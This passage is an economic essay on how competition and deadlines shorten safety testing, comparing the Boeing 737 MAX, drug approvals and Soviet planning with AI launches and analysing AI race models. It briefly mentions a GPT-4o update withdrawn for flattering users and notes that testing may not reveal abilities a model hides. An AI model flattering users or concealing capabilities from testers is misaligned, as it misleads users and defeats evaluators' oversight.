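Boeing's 737 MAX most resembles an AI launch because a competitor determined its timing. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft. In the summer of 2011 American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, decided to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft, and Boeing chose to put new engines on its existing 737, which would take less time than developing a new aircraft.

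The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. They found that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under great financial pressure, which led the company to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

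But Boeing had a warning about MCAS more than four years before the first delivery, so the investigation does not show that the company simply ran out of time for tests. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also had a reason not to draw attention to MCAS. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Competition can thus make a company avoid a particular finding, and a longer testing period does not solve that problem.

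The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, could have refused to approve the aircraft, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey obtained by House staff, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure. These employees were in a similar position to quality inspectors on a Soviet factory's payroll, although they also had duties to an outside authority.

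Boeing bore more of the blame than NASA's managers had. It dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and in 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. The only employee to stand trial, the pilot Mark Forkner, was acquitted.

### Products that can be recalled

The drug studies give the best reason to think that deadlines themselves can reduce safety. Regulators in several countries hurried to approve drugs before a holiday, although they had no competitors and no plan to fulfil. The positions of Earth and Jupiter determined when NASA could launch its Jupiter missions. Deadline pressure can therefore exist without Soviet institutions or commercial rivalry, though both can make it worse.

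The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. An FDA review lasts months and follows years of trials in patients, so rushing a decision in December shortens only a small part of the work. But a tester who gets one week with a model instead of four loses three quarters of the testing time.

AI companies that run models on their own computers also have an advantage over most manufacturers because they can act quickly when they find a fault. The damage from a missed fault depends on how soon someone notices it and acts, and on how much of the harm is permanent. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it because the new version flattered users too much.

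The 737 MAX shows that a recall can come too late even when it is possible. After the first crash, Boeing started work on new software and the FAA warned pilots, but airlines kept flying the aircraft. An FAA analysis estimated that without a correction the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came 132 days after the first. Grounding the aircraft earlier would have been expensive and meant admitting a serious fault. Withdrawing a popular AI model has the same disadvantages.

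With drugs, noticing the harm is the harder step, because a patient may have fallen ill for another reason. Misleading advice from a chatbot can be just as hard to notice. A chatbot's help with a biological weapon could do permanent damage before anyone withdrew the model.

Even after a shuttle has launched, there may be a short time to act on damage. *Columbia* spent 16 days in orbit, during which engineers asked for photographs of the damaged wing and managers declined to obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a rescue or repair that might have brought the crew home.

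Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it can no longer recall the model. The same is true if the weights are stolen.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank" for drugs that regulators approve during a busy period. Officials would check these drugs again in early January, before they go on sale. An AI company could similarly give a new model to a small group first, then repeat the tests before a general release. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, it would have to repeat the tests before anyone outside could download them.

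## Models of racing and of plan targets

A simple rule describes the choice between launching now and testing for longer. Whoever decides should wait one more period if

q × H > C

Here q is the chance that a serious fault is found and fixed in the extra time, H is the loss the decider would personally bear from that fault, and C is what the decider would lose by missing the date. The numbers below are illustrative.

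Suppose q is 0.1, H is 50 and C is 3. Waiting is worth 5, which is more than C, so the decider waits. If the decider would bear only half the blame, H drops to 25 and waiting is worth only 2.5, so the decider launches, even though the machine is no safer. A crew or the public may stand to lose far more than 50, but their loss affects the decision only to the extent that the decider will be held responsible for it or cares about it.

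The decider waits when q exceeds C/H, which is 6 percent in the first case and 12 percent in the second. General Kamanin, who did not object to Soyuz 1 after three failed tests, behaved as if his threshold were very high.

Under a plan, unlike in a race, C jumps at the deadline. A factory manager with a month-end bonus worth 3 loses little from a week's delay on the 10th, but loses 3 from the same delay on the last day. Once the bonus is gone, another week's delay matters little until it threatens the next month's target. An anniversary deadline produces the same kind of jump.

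In a race, C depends on what rivals do. Suppose coming second means a loss of 3 and waiting has no other downside. If the decider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will launch within the week, C is 1.5, and even the decider with the smaller share of blame waits. That person launches only if the chance is above 83 percent. Two companies can therefore both launch because each expects the other to, even though both would have waited if each had trusted the other to wait.

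### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates all the launches in dispute. It describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

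Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, which matters in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to be harmed by making its own AI dangerous.

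The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

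When every team's skill is public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, so close races are the most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other.

That conclusion assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects the outcome, so a small lead only improves a state's odds. In this model, states that learn each other's capabilities cut safety if they are close and take more care if they are far apart. Unless a small lead nearly decides the race, the added care outweighs the cuts, and public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is less risky than private knowledge.

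The 2013 model fits the launch of GPT-4o in one respect, if OpenAI did aim to be a day ahead of Google. But the prize was a day's attention, whereas in the model one team wins for good. Google and OpenAI have since swapped positions. In the model, each team also chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't slow down after seeing a rival do so.

### Races in which companies slow down

Several newer models let companies respond to each other, and in some of them competitors can hold back without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. Knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

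The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is low, both firms race, and permanent restraint cannot last because either firm would gain by breaking away.
- If the danger is intermediate, both racing and restraint can last. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If the danger is high, restraint can last and a permanent race cannot. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

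In one example from the intermediate range, a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep the firm racing, even though both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

Competition therefore need not make firms reckless if a disaster would ruin them and they can see what their rivals are doing. In the simple rule, H is then very large for everyone who decides. This reason for restraint is missing for much of the harm alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI, because a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice does not end the company's profits, let alone its competitors'.

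Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that keeps its new models internal for months can build a lead before its rival notices. In the intermediate range, restraint lasts only if the rival notices soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies, such as METR's, could help by revealing progress earlier. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite result because the teams in their model cannot use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint.

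In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists assume that a firm which stops cannot start again and that each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. With little trust, both firms continue until disaster strikes, but two sensible firms with a lot of trust almost never do. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather the other stopped first.

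For ordinary faults, competition can raise spending on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers firms that build services on one supplier's model, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. An agency that prevents costly bad advice has lower costs and takes business from the others, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, for which customers cannot punish a careless firm after the event.

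*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is less encouraging. It models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching the goal will do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

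UChicago Harris also reports that a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more doubtful. In that model, rivals may slow down or speed up when one laboratory holds back, depending on the size of the prize. Even when they slow down, one laboratory's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds everyone.

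Gan's calculation is close to the simple rule. It asks how much one more month must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept the delay. The measure of danger is cumulative hazard, which for small risks is about the same as the probability of catastrophe. Three laboratories under a common rule would accept a month that lowered it by 0.25 percentage points. If they race, the month must lower it by 8.3 points. The higher threshold has three parts:

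- 0.25 points come from the ordinary preference for earlier profits, which exists without a race.
- 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 points come from the chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving early.

Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on making models more capable, then calculated how strongly the prize must reward speed to produce that result, so these figures are not evidence that laboratories race this hard. Gan also assumed a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The more useful result is that a prize for arriving first can outweigh a large reduction in a shared danger.

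The same model is a reason not to rely on safety work alone. If every laboratory had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing laboratories would also raise capability work from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would fall further if they kept capability work at 50 percent.

### Targets that rise after success

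Economists who studied Soviet planning mostly asked why managers produced too little. A planner who sees a factory make 110 tractors instead of 100 learns that it can make more, and may raise next year's target. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models how a manager, choosing over many periods, weighs a higher reward today against harder targets later.

In a simplified example, a manager gains one rouble for each unit above the target and loses one for each unit below it. Every year the planner moves the target halfway from its old level to the factory's actual output. One extra unit this year earns a rouble but raises the target by half a unit next year, a quarter the year after, and so on. If output goes back to normal, those higher targets eventually cost the manager the whole rouble. A manager who discounts the future at 10 percent a year counts the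 loss as 83 kopecks, so the extra unit is worth only 17 kopecks.

The planner could avoid this by promising not to raise the target, but the promise is hard to believe. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analyse a planner who cannot commit in this way. The planner does not know whether a firm is highly productive, and the planner sets new terms after seeing the firm's first results. A productive firm has a reason to appear unproductive, because it will then get easier terms. To get the firm to reveal what it can do, the planner may have to offer a higher initial reward than would otherwise make sense.

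Neither model explains storming at the end of a plan period. To explain it, a model needs pay that jumps when the factory reaches its target, as it did with Soviet bonuses. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, combines such a fixed bonus with rising targets and questions the conventional view that managers simply hold back. A manager with these incentives wants to reach 100 percent and has little reason to go far beyond it. The armament factory that reported 101.5 percent of its programme in April 1944 fits this pattern, although it is a single case and the figure was false.

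The two incentives affect tests in opposite ways. A manager who hides some of the factory's capacity has spare time that inspectors could use. But if late deliveries use up that time, the jump in pay for meeting the plan makes it tempting to skip the inspectors' checks.

Freixas and colleagues expected the same problem wherever one party sets terms for another over a long period, including inside a company. It could apply to testing time, because if a safety team finishes in one week under protest, managers learn that one week is possible and may plan for it next time. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week, and a year later some testers had even less time with o3. No one has shown that the first caused the second. If it did, testers would have a reason to let a launch be delayed instead of rushing to meet the date.

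Economists have disagreed about whether Soviet planners raised targets after success. In 1980, David Granick used statistics to argue that they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* disputes this with a different reading of his Soviet sources and with East German data showing that officials adjusted targets partly in response to performance. The effect on incentives is also uncertain. In *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of company managers surveyed every year from 2011 to 2019, targets rose after good results, but the predicted loss of incentive did not appear. This may be because managers trusted their companies to keep targets reasonable, while Soviet managers had less reason for such trust.

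### What a week of testing can find

The value of waiting also depends on q, the chance that more testing will find something. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. Suppose that a fault takes eight weeks to find on average and that testers are equally likely to find it in any week in which it is still hidden. The chance of finding it within t weeks is then 1 − e^(−t/8), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718:

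| Length of test | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 12% |
| 4 weeks (20 business days) | 39% |
| 26 weeks | 96% |

Testers would have to work 26 times as fast to have a 96 percent chance of finding a fault in one week. Automation, OpenAI's explanation for its shorter tests, might achieve that for tests that already exist, but it helps less with faults that only an expert would think to look for. If half of the possible faults require an expert and automation speeds up only the search for the other half, a week of testing would have about a 54 percent chance of finding a fault.

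A week of testing that finds nothing should also be only slightly reassuring. If there was a 50 percent chance before testing that the model had such a fault, one week without findings lowers that chance to 47 percent, and 26 such weeks lower it to about 4 percent.

These numbers give a value of q to use in the rule for waiting. If there is a 50 percent chance that the fault exists and the company can fix whatever it finds, q for the first week is about 0.06. If H is 50, that week is worth 2.9, so a decider who would lose 3 by waiting would launch.

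However, a decider who looks only one week ahead can make a mistake. Four weeks of testing are worth 9.8. If missing the date brings a single loss of 3, such as a lost bonus or a missed holiday, the decider should accept it and test for all four weeks. If a rival's progress brings a loss of 3 every week, the total over four weeks is 12, which exceeds 9.8, and the decider should launch. The pressure to launch falls once a fixed date has passed, but in a race it can return each week.

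The results are most sensitive to how long the fault takes to find. If the average is four weeks instead of eight, one week of testing has a 22 percent chance of finding it, and if the average is 16 weeks, the chance is 6 percent. The eight-week figure is a weak basis for a general estimate because it comes from one anonymous tester's account of one model. Assuming a constant rate of discovery is another simplification, and even 26 weeks of testing may not reveal abilities that a model hides.

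H matters most to the decision and is the hardest to estimate. It includes a chief executive's fear of lawsuits, concern for other people, and belief about whether anyone would trace the harm back to the launch.

### Predictions that evidence could check

The models' predictions about dates are the easiest to test. If a deadline creates a jump in C, launches and reports should cluster just before it, as drug approvals do before the end of the year. Researchers could use Soviet archives to check whether factories' monthly results cluster just above 100 percent of plan and whether targets rose the following year. For AI companies, they would need launch plans from before and after a rival announced an event. OpenAI's internal schedules could show whether it moved GPT-4o to 13 May because of Google.

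The claim that more competitors lead to shorter tests is harder to check. OpenAI's tests became shorter as it gained strong rivals, but its tools also improved, which may have shortened the tests too. Comparing several companies in the same year would reduce this problem, but it requires knowing when each company gave testers a near-final model, and few companies publish that date.

The models also differ on which competitor takes the most risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, finds that a state that is behind will often wait until it catches up before using a risky technology, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. In a laboratory experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people instead chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind, in a race of at least five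 rounds. Google's hurried release of Bard fits this result, but GPT-4o fits it less well, since OpenAI was ahead of Google when it cut the tests to a week. The participants also had much less at stake than a company does.

If a court held an executive personally liable for releasing a model too soon, researchers could test the effect of blame by comparing testing times before and after the ruling. The Soviet record allows a rougher comparison, because officials punished nobody for the R-16 explosion but dismissed people after Soyuz 1. Delays may have become more common after the dismissals, but the Moon race was also ending, which would have reduced the disadvantage of waiting.

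The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that firms hold back when the shared danger is high, but they only weakly support it because OpenAI had just had a serious security incident. At intermediate levels of danger, the model allows both racing and restraint, so almost any behaviour would fit.

Most of the race models depend on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which no historical record can supply. Soviet engineers could learn from a sequence of failed rockets, and the four drop tests that did not reveal the Soyuz parachute fault show how a particular test performed, but an AI catastrophe that ended the industry would leave no later launches to compare it with.
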